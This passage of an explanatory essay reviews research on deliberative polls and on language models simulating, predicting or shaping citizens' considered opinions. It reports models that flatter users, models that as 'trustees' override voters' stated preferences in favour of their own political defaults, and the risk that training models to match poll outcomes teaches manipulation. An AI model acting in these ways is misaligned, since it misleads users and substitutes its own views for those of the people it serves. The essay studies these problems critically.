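### Does deliberation favour one side?

If deliberation pushes people in the same direction whatever the issue, their new opinions may reflect the format more than the arguments. The American judge Richard Posner suspected that advocates of deliberation wanted particular political outcomes, and he called the movement "a power grab by the articulate class". Critics on the left have made similar accusations about forums on the federal budget.

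*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for such a pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. Coders who didn't know the study's purpose rated the values each statement expressed. Whether a statement was liberal or conservative had almost no relation to how opinion on it changed (a correlation of 0.02). Participants did tend to move towards cosmopolitan statements, which favour cooperation across borders (0.21), and less strongly towards egalitarian ones (0.17). The study also reports a marginal shift towards collectivist statements, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements could easily be chance.

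The correlation for cosmopolitan statements accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how opinions changed. It was stronger, at 0.43, among the 25 statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs. Participants may have learned something true about the world, or the briefings may have been slanted. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it omits every statement on which opinion stayed the same. America in One Room fits the finding of no general left–right bias, since participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four topics. More than 90 per cent of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

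A second test is whether people's opinions become more coherent. People who understand an issue better might see how questions about it are connected, and their answers should then be more consistent with each other. Sturgis and colleagues (2005) checked this with data from British deliberative polls. They found that answers became more consistent on some topics, but not in general.

This counts against the idea that deliberation reliably turns scattered answers into an organised outlook, but it doesn't show that people thought badly. After the Manchester weekend, participants wanted to send fewer offenders to prison but still supported the death penalty. That combination may score as less coherent on a statistical test than being tough or lenient on everything, but someone can have good reasons for it.

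### How many people change places?

A group can become more united or more divided in different ways, which averages don't show. Perhaps everyone moves halfway towards the middle, so that the strongest supporter of a proposal is still its strongest supporter. Or some supporters become sceptics while some sceptics become supporters. Goyal and colleagues call the second process opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation. For every possible pair of people, they check whether the one who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards:

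τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

If everyone keeps their place, τ is 1. If 65 pairs in 100 keep their order and 35 reverse it, τ is 0.30.

They applied this to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The first, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. It had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. For the typical question, τ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 among controls. The second poll, in 2023, was about generative AI, and τ was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 among controls. Participants changed places more than controls on 69 of the 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of the 44 in the second.

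The effect of deliberation is very consistent but small. In the 2022 poll, about 38 in 100 pairs reversed their order among people who deliberated, compared with about 35 in 100 among people who only answered the same survey twice. Most of the reversals would therefore have happened without deliberation, as Converse or Zaller and Feldman would have expected for subjects that few people had thought about. Attributing every change between two surveys to deliberation greatly overestimates its effect on individuals.

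Goyal and colleagues think extra mixing suggests people have reconsidered their positions. It could also mean that people's answers became more random, which would lower τ in the same way. Researchers could check by surveying participants again a few days later, since reconsidered opinions should be steadier than random ones. The share of "no opinion" answers in the 2022 poll fell more among participants (from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent) than among controls (from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent), which is one sign in favour of deliberation. The calculation of τ leaves these answers out, so it misses people who formed an opinion for the first time.

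Deliberation did not reliably make people's opinions more alike either. In 2022, participants' answers became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with only two for the controls. A model therefore can't estimate considered opinion just by moving everyone's survey answers towards the middle.

### Is a considered opinion an interest?

Supporters of deliberative polls sometimes connect deliberation with people's interests. Luskin and colleagues ask how well the preferences in ordinary polls fit respondents' "own fundamental values and interests", and hope that deliberative polls can help answer this. Deliberation can help people notice what a policy would do to them. If the tenant discussed the lease rule with a dozen other residents, one of them might well mention having to pay for an empty flat after moving.

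But the questionnaire asks what the government should do, and people don't answer only for themselves. In Dallas, Democrats who turned against baby bonds and other expensive proposals raised concerns about the national debt. A parent among them could have decided that the country couldn't afford the bonds, even though her own child would have gained from one. In Manchester, experts asked participants to imagine that the police had wrongly accused them of a crime. Those who then gave more weight to the right to silence may have been thinking of other people, since few of them were likely to need it themselves.

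Deliberation is partly meant to make people look beyond their own interests. John Stuart Mill, whom Fishkin and colleagues quote, valued service on juries and in local offices because it requires a citizen "to weigh interests not his own". Gastil and colleagues suggest that deliberation's emphasis on the common good may make people more inclined to favour collective solutions. The more participants weigh other people's interests, the less we can learn from their answers about what would be good for them in particular.

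The people with the most at stake may also be absent from the deliberation. Participants in Dallas discussed whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country, but all were registered voters, so none were undocumented themselves. Some spoke about undocumented relatives or friends, and opinion became more sympathetic. But these were still voters' considered opinions about other people's lives, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would not be representing the immigrants' interests.

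The opinion someone holds after deliberating is therefore better evidence of how she would want to vote than of what would benefit her. If the tenant still supported the lease rule for her neighbours' sake after deliberating, a model casting her vote would have good reason to vote yes. But if the same model were negotiating her next lease, it should still ask the landlord to let her leave after six months.

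## Can models predict or improve considered opinions?

A deliberative poll takes a weekend and a large budget, so most people will never form a considered opinion that way on most issues. A language model might help by predicting how someone's view would change if she deliberated, or by talking the issue through with her so that her view changes as it would in deliberation. A model might do one of these well and the other badly. Predicting whether the tenant would change her mind about the lease rule requires knowing which arguments would move her, but a model may only need to mention that the rule conflicts with her plan to leave to help her think it through.

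### Simulating America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether models can predict considered opinions by simulating part of the 2019 America in One Room poll. They built 526 personas from the real participants' party affiliation and twelve other attributes, such as age, income and state. A model answered survey questions as each persona, read a balanced briefing, and answered again without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20. Three other models answered 20 questions for 100 personas. All the models had to reply with only a number, without reasoning first.

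Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how well each of five statements described people in the opposing party. Four of the statements were critical, so a drop in the ratings generally means less hostility.

| | Personas | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
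| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, while the real participants became less so. Three models' personas moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far as the participants. DeepSeek V3's barely moved. The participants' average change was small because individual changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Their answers moved by an average of 2.09 points regardless of direction.

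It also hides some goodwill, because the fifth statement was a compliment.

| Statement about the other party | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons, though the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

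The published averages include the last row without reversing its sign, so people's growing respect for their opponents counts as growing hostility. Reversing the sign gives averages of −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people, but Gemini's shift is now about twice as large as theirs instead of more than six times as large.

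GPT-5.1's answers moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 policy questions, a better result than on questions about the other party. Wali and Tayyab conclude that models can predict what groups believe but not how those beliefs shift. The first half of that conclusion is generous, because before any briefing, GPT-5.1's personas gave an average rating of 4.47 to the statement that the other party believes untrue things, compared with 7.67 from the real participants.

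### Does the missing weekend explain the gap?

The people in Dallas questioned experts and talked to each other for a weekend, while the personas only read. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that this may account for some of the difference. It could explain why DeepSeek V3's personas didn't change their view of the other party, since people who only read a briefing might not have either. But it can't explain why other models' personas changed more than the people did, despite receiving less of the treatment.

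GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to judge, because no group of people read the briefing without also discussing it. Wali and Tayyab cite research on 52 issues in which accurate information almost never pushed people's beliefs in the opposite direction, but that research was about facts, not feelings towards a party. When they added a simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

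Part of the gap seems to come from the prompts. In another test, the researchers replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then shifted by −0.75, more than people had shifted after a weekend spent on politics. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content makes the two models diverge. That seems right, but irrelevant text can also move a persona's answer by three-quarters of a point. If we treat the irrelevant articles as a control, the political content moved Gemini by −0.61 and GPT-5.1 by +1.25.

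The wording of the questions also mattered. The survey referred to "those people" and relied on context to identify them. When the prompt named the opposing party instead, Gemini's shift shrank to −0.34. This removed most of its overshoot, since Democrats and Republicans in the real poll had shifted by about −0.19. GPT-5.1 still shifted in the wrong direction, by +0.24.

Wali and Tayyab attribute this to "self-sycophancy", by which they mean that models conform to their own stereotype of the persona. They think GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as hating the other side, and Gemini stereotypes them as favouring their own. But Gemini's personas agreed more with statements about their own party after the briefing (+0.42), even though most of the statements were critical, which fits this explanation badly.

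A fairer comparison would give people and models the same thing to read. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this with 391 people in the United Kingdom in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Each person rated a proposal, such as a universal basic income, on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's demographics, personality and real first answer. For five of the six, the predicted second answers were not detectably too high or too low on average, so the bias largely disappeared without the weekend to complicate the comparison.

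Individual predictions were still poor, with an average error of 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model. Models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also could not predict which of the three comments a person would find convincing. For every model, the correlation between its ranking and the person's own was close to zero. When the models had to predict the first answer from the person's description, all six failed to predict the second. In tests on three of the models, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

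So a person's stated opinion is useful for predicting her considered one, mainly because people often stay close to their original view, but it doesn't show what would change her mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models can predict what changes people's minds, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. It took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful reply and one unsuccessful one, and asked eight models to judge each reply while playing the person who had posted. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. That bias is worrying in the tenant's case, because a consideration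 missing from her original answer might change her mind.

Models do better when researchers only need the direction of an average effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided as a group or advised a leader. One experiment described the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The simulated effect pointed the same way as the human one in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several effects, but not consistently their size. Such predictions could help a researcher choose which briefing to test on people, but they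 are much less useful for finding out what one tenant would think.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated it with newer models and included the discussion that Wali and Tayyab's main test left out. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from records of real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered a survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

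The researchers also ran a *sealed monologue*, in which each agent spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier statements. If debate changes minds because agents hear each other, the two versions should produce different results. The table shows the percentage of those who took a side who favoured resuming construction.

| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
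|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

From start to finish, the real panel favoured resuming construction. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it, regardless of their initial views. The final results of debate and monologue differed by at most 9 percentage points, and neither version reproduced the real panel's final result for any model.

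Opinion in the panel changed more than its figures suggest, because they leave out undecided people, whose share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. Most of the change came from people forming an opinion. When the simulated agents could also say they were undecided, between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start, depending on the model. The simulations therefore began with the wrong share of undecided agents as well as the wrong balance of opinion.

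When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so the mismatch did not come from lacking that information. Having the information did not cause the mismatch either, since giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

Another test suggests why hearing other agents made so little difference. Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label identifying its source. With GPT-6-sol, 18 per cent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's, 75 per cent when it had no label, and 93 per cent when it was labelled as the agent's own from its last turn. The agents seem mainly to have been keeping their answers consistent with whatever they had apparently just said, which differs from the way a person might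 reasonably trust an expert more than a stranger.

In separate debates on other Korean policies, GPT-6-sol's groups of six agents tended to reach a similar result on six of seven questions, whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other, or were split evenly. The result evidently came more from the model than from the people it was imitating. Reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed this, because when two other models graded them for qualities such as justification and respect, groups in which no agent changed its mind scored about as well as groups in which nearly half did.

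Three rounds of short statements are also a poor substitute for a three-day session with experts and moderators. The summaries were only about 340 Korean characters each, and the models ran with reasoning switched off. A richer simulation might do better, but it would have to correct errors that were present before the discussion began. Giving the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents then adopted the side they were given.

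### Does talking to a model work like deliberation?

A model might help people reach considered opinions even if it can't predict them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared chatbot conversations with four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 people, asked each for their views on one group of these proposals and randomly assigned them to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Then everyone answered the questions again.

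About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers calculated the average change after conversations and compared it with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if there were really none. The control group showed no detectable association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the subject mattered, not just answering twice or using a chatbot. However, the control group was only a third as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect.

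The conversations did not detectably change the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which widened by 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Individual views became slightly more spread out, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). In the original polls, the gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points and individual views had become less spread out.

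Both results can be true because the main comparison averages over everyone. Suppose a city has equal numbers of tenants and homeowners, who rate the lease rule from 0 to 10, and that a deliberative poll and a set of chatbot conversations produce the same average shift in their ratings.

| | Before | After the poll | After the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Home owners | 4 | 4 | 2 |
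| Everyone | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap between the groups | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In the poll, tenants came to see problems with the rule, while in the conversations, owners who already disliked it came to dislike it more. Comparing average shifts can't distinguish these two changes.

A correlation can also be high when the shifts differ in size or even direction. If deliberation changes support for four proposals by −2, −1, +1 and +2 points, and conversations change it by +1, +1.5, +2.5 and +3, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the conversations raised support for two proposals that lost support in deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues found that proposals which gained more in the deliberative polls tended to gain more in the conversations. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that chatbots push people's views in directions unrelated to what they would think after deliberating. The result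 doesn't show that a particular user reached the view she would have reached in a deliberative poll, or that she reached it for similar reasons.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the party gap may have persisted because models tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that chatbot users never meet anyone from the other party. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot and also meet someone from the other party. They assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views, to reflect in writing, or to watch an unrelated video. Then everyone discussed a policy in groups of three, most of which included people on opposite sides.

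After using the chatbot, 30 per cent of people had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent after writing and 17 per cent after watching the video. By the end of the discussion, the total change was about the same in all three conditions (between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), so the chatbot had made some of the change happen earlier. The distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank during the discussion in every condition, by 0.37 points in the video condition and 0.56 in the chatbot condition. Groups that had used the chatbot also scored higher for argument quality when a model graded their messages.

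This looks like a better use of a model than replacing the discussion. Li and colleagues stress that they designed their chatbot not to steer anyone, unlike ordinary assistants, which people use to get answers. Taking part may matter even when the other speakers are not human. Anthis and colleagues found that people changed their views more by joining a discussion than by sending an agent, even though the other four participants were AI agents.

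### Why not train models to match the polls?

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers against training a model until its influence on users matches the results of deliberative polls, even if such a match is a good sign. The benchmark is meant to detect manipulation, but training on it could teach a model to manipulate users, because it would reward any method that produces the same change of opinion as a poll. For example, deliberation greatly reduced Democrats' support for baby bonds, and a model could score well on that issue by frightening users about the national debt.

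A model might also influence people better than a poll did, because it could have newer evidence or information about the user that no general briefing contains. A city's deliberative poll might raise support for the lease rule, while the tenant might support it less after learning from a model that it conflicts with her move. Training the model to match the poll would then penalise it for giving her relevant information. Polls also go out of date, and somebody has to decide what goes into their briefings. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences between a model's influence and a poll's case by case.

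### From first answers to reflective preferences

Someone might still hope that a model with a high enough match score has learned enough about a person to work out what she would think after reflection. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested a closely related assumption. They used data from an experiment on eleven ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three models simulated the participants, and Li and Ji measured how closely each simulation matched people's answers and how accurately it estimated the change that each method caused.

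The models' errors in matching answers were only 7 per cent larger than those of two standard statistical methods, but their errors in estimating change were about twice as large. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

Trying to improve the match with people's answers could make a model worse at estimating a treatment's effects. Li and Ji chose between prompts as a developer might, by checking which one best reproduced the answers of people who had received no treatment. For all three models, this was a prompt that included examples from similar respondents, and it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of what people would do, as opposed to what they would say, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The three models were small and are now old, so the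 size of these errors may not apply to current ones. But for any model, it makes sense to test the match and the estimated effects separately, because a simulation can be wrong by the same amount before and after a treatment and still get the change exactly right, or be nearly right both times and get the direction of a small change wrong.

Researchers can check a predicted considered opinion by letting people deliberate and asking them again, but they have no such check for reflective preferences, meaning what someone would want after adequate reflection. The best available test of a model's predictions about these preferences is whether it can predict the considered opinions that people report, and so far models do this unreliably.

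A model that fails that test may still be right about someone's reflective preferences, because a weekend's deliberation is imperfect and people's views afterwards may depend on who was in their group. A capable model that knew the tenant's plans and reasoned carefully about the lease might come closer to what she would want on reflection than a deliberative poll would. The evidence for that would be its knowledge of her circumstances and the quality of its reasoning, both of which she could examine. Correctly predicting that she would say yes to the survey would add very little evidence.

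## What happens when a model votes by interests instead of opinions?

A model that can't reliably predict how reflection would change the tenant's mind could set her opinions aside and vote for the result it estimates would be better for her life. Fulay and colleagues tried this in October 2025 by having models vote twice on behalf of the same people, once as delegates predicting how each person would vote and once as trustees estimating what would benefit that person.

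### A hundred invented voters

OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 100 American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents) and wrote a biography for each. One, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who volunteers at his church and cares about immigration reform.

The voters considered 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, increasing immigration and giving everyone over 65 a state pension. Fulay and colleagues judged that experts largely agree on the other five: restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, putting fluoride in water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy also appeared in an opposite wording, so answering yes to everything would produce contradictory votes.

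Four models took part: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each gave three kinds of answer:

- For its *default stance*, the model said whether it supported a policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. It saw no biography.
- As a *delegate*, it read a biography and predicted the vote. There were five versions of the prompt, including "How would this person vote on the given issue?"
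- As a *trustee*, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for the person. Three prompts asked for a short-term and a long-term score, and three asked for a score for each of six five-year periods.

### Turning scores into votes

The trustee doesn't choose a vote directly. A formula combines its scores into a total utility, U, for each result, and the vote goes to the result with the higher total. For the six periods, the formula is

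U = u₀ + α·u₁ + α²·u₂ + α³·u₃ + α⁴·u₄ + α⁵·u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. Here a *higher* α favours the *long term*. At 1, all six periods count equally, and at 0 only the first counts.

For the pair of scores, the formula is

U = α·u_short + (1 − α)·u_long

Here a *higher* α favours the *short term*, and at 1 the long term doesn't count at all.

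In this invented example, a model scores the lease rule for a tenant who plans to stay in the city. The rule protects her from eviction now, but the model predicts that some landlords will sell later, which would make flats harder to find.

| | Short term | Long term | U when α = 0.8 | U when α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule passes | 80 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| The rule fails | 50 | 70 | 54 | 66 |

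The model votes yes when α is 0.8, which favours the short term in this formula, and no when α is 0.2. The vote switches at about 0.57, even though the tenant and the rule stay the same.

The results are also harder to interpret because α runs in opposite directions in the two formulas. Fulay and colleagues average the two methods at each value of α and treat α = 1 as the long-term setting, which fits only the six-period formula as printed. If they wrote the other formula backwards by mistake, the results can be taken as reported. Otherwise, the figures for long-term voting include votes that gave no weight to the long term.

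The weight can decide the vote, as in the published example of Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, against 75 and 50 without it, so her vote flips when α passes 0.5. In another example, GPT-4o would vote yes at any weight on a universal pension for Margaret, a Republican in poor health, because it scored the pension at 85 and 90 for her, against 50 and 40 without one. As her delegate, it had predicted she would vote no, so asking what would benefit her was enough to reverse the vote. The model's explanation covered the income she would receive, but not the taxes that would pay for it or her belief in self-reliance.

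### Where the votes moved

On contested policies, trustees that favoured the long term agreed with the model's default stance more often than delegates did.

| Agreement with the default stance, contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| *All models:* Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
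| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The default stances were mostly liberal, so Republicans' votes changed most. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 per cent among delegates to 92 per cent among trustees.

Agreement with experts mostly rose too, from 68 to 87 per cent for Republican voters and from 79 to 88 per cent for those on low incomes. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with experts slightly less as a trustee. This may be because its votes were inconsistent, since it always voted to keep tariffs low but also voted to raise them 97 per cent of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to give stable scores. GPT-4o was less inconsistent, always voting for low tariffs but voting for higher ones 44 per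 cent of the time.

### Better judgement or the model's own politics?

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree but bring in the model's bias where experts disagree. The experiment can't establish the first claim because it can't distinguish a move towards the experts from a move towards the model's default stance. The models' defaults already matched the experts on 39 of 40 answers (the exception was Claude Sonnet, which opposed both allowing and banning genetically modified food), so a trustee that ignored the voter and repeated the default would have scored almost perfectly.

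Researchers could test whether a model's votes as a trustee follow its view or the evidence by using issues on which its default view is mistaken. They could also instruct the model to hold a mistaken view and run the same test.

Bias alone doesn't explain the drift on contested policies either. The default prompt asked about society, while the trustee prompts asked about one person. Free healthcare, pensions and housing tend to benefit people with little money, so even an unbiased trustee would often take the liberal position and vote for these policies on behalf of poorer voters. Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage fit this explanation. It opposed an increase by default, but voted for one more often as a trustee (72 per cent) than as a delegate (64 per cent).

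Similar interests could also explain why the gap between Democratic and Republican voters shrank from 73 points to 24. Two people with the same job and illness may gain equally from a pension, whichever party they support.

The immigration votes are harder to explain this way, because immigration can affect a builder and a hospital manager differently. Yet three of the four models each cast at least 92 per cent of their trustee votes for an increase, which looks more like a general opinion about immigration than a hundred separate judgements.

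Experts can agree about a policy that doesn't benefit everyone. Low tariffs, for example, can make a country richer but put some factory workers out of work. Seventeen of the invented voters worked in production, transport or moving materials, yet three of the models cast every trustee vote for keeping tariffs low. Those votes count as perfect agreement with the experts, but they may have been wrong for some of the seventeen.

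Nobody could check the models' votes by asking the voters how they would have voted or, years later, how a policy had affected them, because the voters didn't exist. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with real people. The models are also long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones since the study appeared at a conference in March 2026.

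Newer models might drift in other directions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 Swiss referendum questions to several models. GPT-5.4 sided with the Swiss public on 97.9 per cent of them and Grok on 60.4 per cent. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected both progressive and conservative proposals. A trustee that drifted towards Grok's default would mostly vote to leave things as they are.

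### Can a model tell which life someone would prefer?

To score a policy for someone, a trustee has to judge how much one good is worth to her compared with another, such as a higher income compared with an easier job. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a newer model, GPT-5.4, make such trade-offs. Participants read pairs of fictional life stories, with randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model, told only that it was an adult American, chose from the same pairs. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US population.

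Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time. When the model reasoned first, it agreed with a person about 68 per cent of the time, so its choice predicted a stranger's better than another person's did.

Part of its advantage was consistency. When people saw a pair again about four weeks later, the correlation between their two choices was only 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people choose at random with probability ν and otherwise follow a stable preference. The correlation is then

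(1 − ν)² = 0.49

which makes ν about 0.3. After allowing for this noise, they estimate that on an average pair 80 per cent of people really prefer one life and 20 per cent the other. The model identified the majority's preference for an estimated 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned.

The model was also roughly right about the trade-offs when it answered directly. It gave longevity 44 per cent more weight relative to income than people did, and hardship at work 32 per cent less, but both differences could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave longevity 126 per cent more weight, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on feeling than on deliberation. If so, Fulay and colleagues may not have got the best estimates from their trustee prompts, which asked for reasons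 along with the scores.

All of this concerns the average American. The researchers also tried telling the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with eight answers about matters such as risk, money and living a long life. The correlation between its choices and people's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned. The details changed the model's choices but did not reliably improve them. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal a particular individual's preferences.

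The estimates suggest how risky it would be to overrule an individual on this basis. Suppose a model always picks the life that most people prefer, and one person picks the other. She may have chosen by mistake, or she may belong to the minority who prefer that life. People answer at random 30 per cent of the time, and half of those answers will match their preference by chance, so they choose against their own preference 15 per cent of the time.

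| Why they disagree | Calculation | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| She shares the majority's preference but slipped | 0.80 × 0.15 | 12% |
| She belongs to the minority and chose correctly | 0.20 × 0.85 | 17% |

When the two disagree, she is right in 17 of 29 cases, or about 59 per cent. The model would do better to accept her answer, even with perfect information about what most people want.

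The calculation counts only random slips as mistakes, so a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a stable preference. The tenant's support for the lease rule is this kind of mistake, because she would give the same answer next month unless somebody pointed out the conflict with her move.

### When agreeing with people harms them

Research on sycophancy shows that going along with what people say can harm them, though it may seem safer because models know so little about individuals. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* explains that models learn sycophancy partly because the people who rank their answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones. Neither a delegate who tells the city what the tenant thinks nor a sycophantic adviser who tells her she is right examines her present view.

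Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. No outsider had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. But the effects were larger in two other experiments, where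 participants imagined being someone whom forum members had already judged to be in the wrong.

User ratings can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and had a simulated user push it towards wrong answers. The model was 81.9 per cent accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent when told to be highly sycophantic. Yet real users found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. In policy discussions, how often people changed their opinions did not detectably differ between versions, although with only about 50 people per version the study could have missed a small effect.

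Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions on topics such as investments, donations and public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. An ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. They also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the effect, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

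These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering adviser may be better than none but worse than an honest one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced its benefit, and users wanted to use it again slightly less. The benefit seems to come from the information the chatbot provides. If a model praises the tenant's support for the lease rule but also mentions that the lease would bind her for twelve months, she may notice the problem.

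### Overruling people and obeying them

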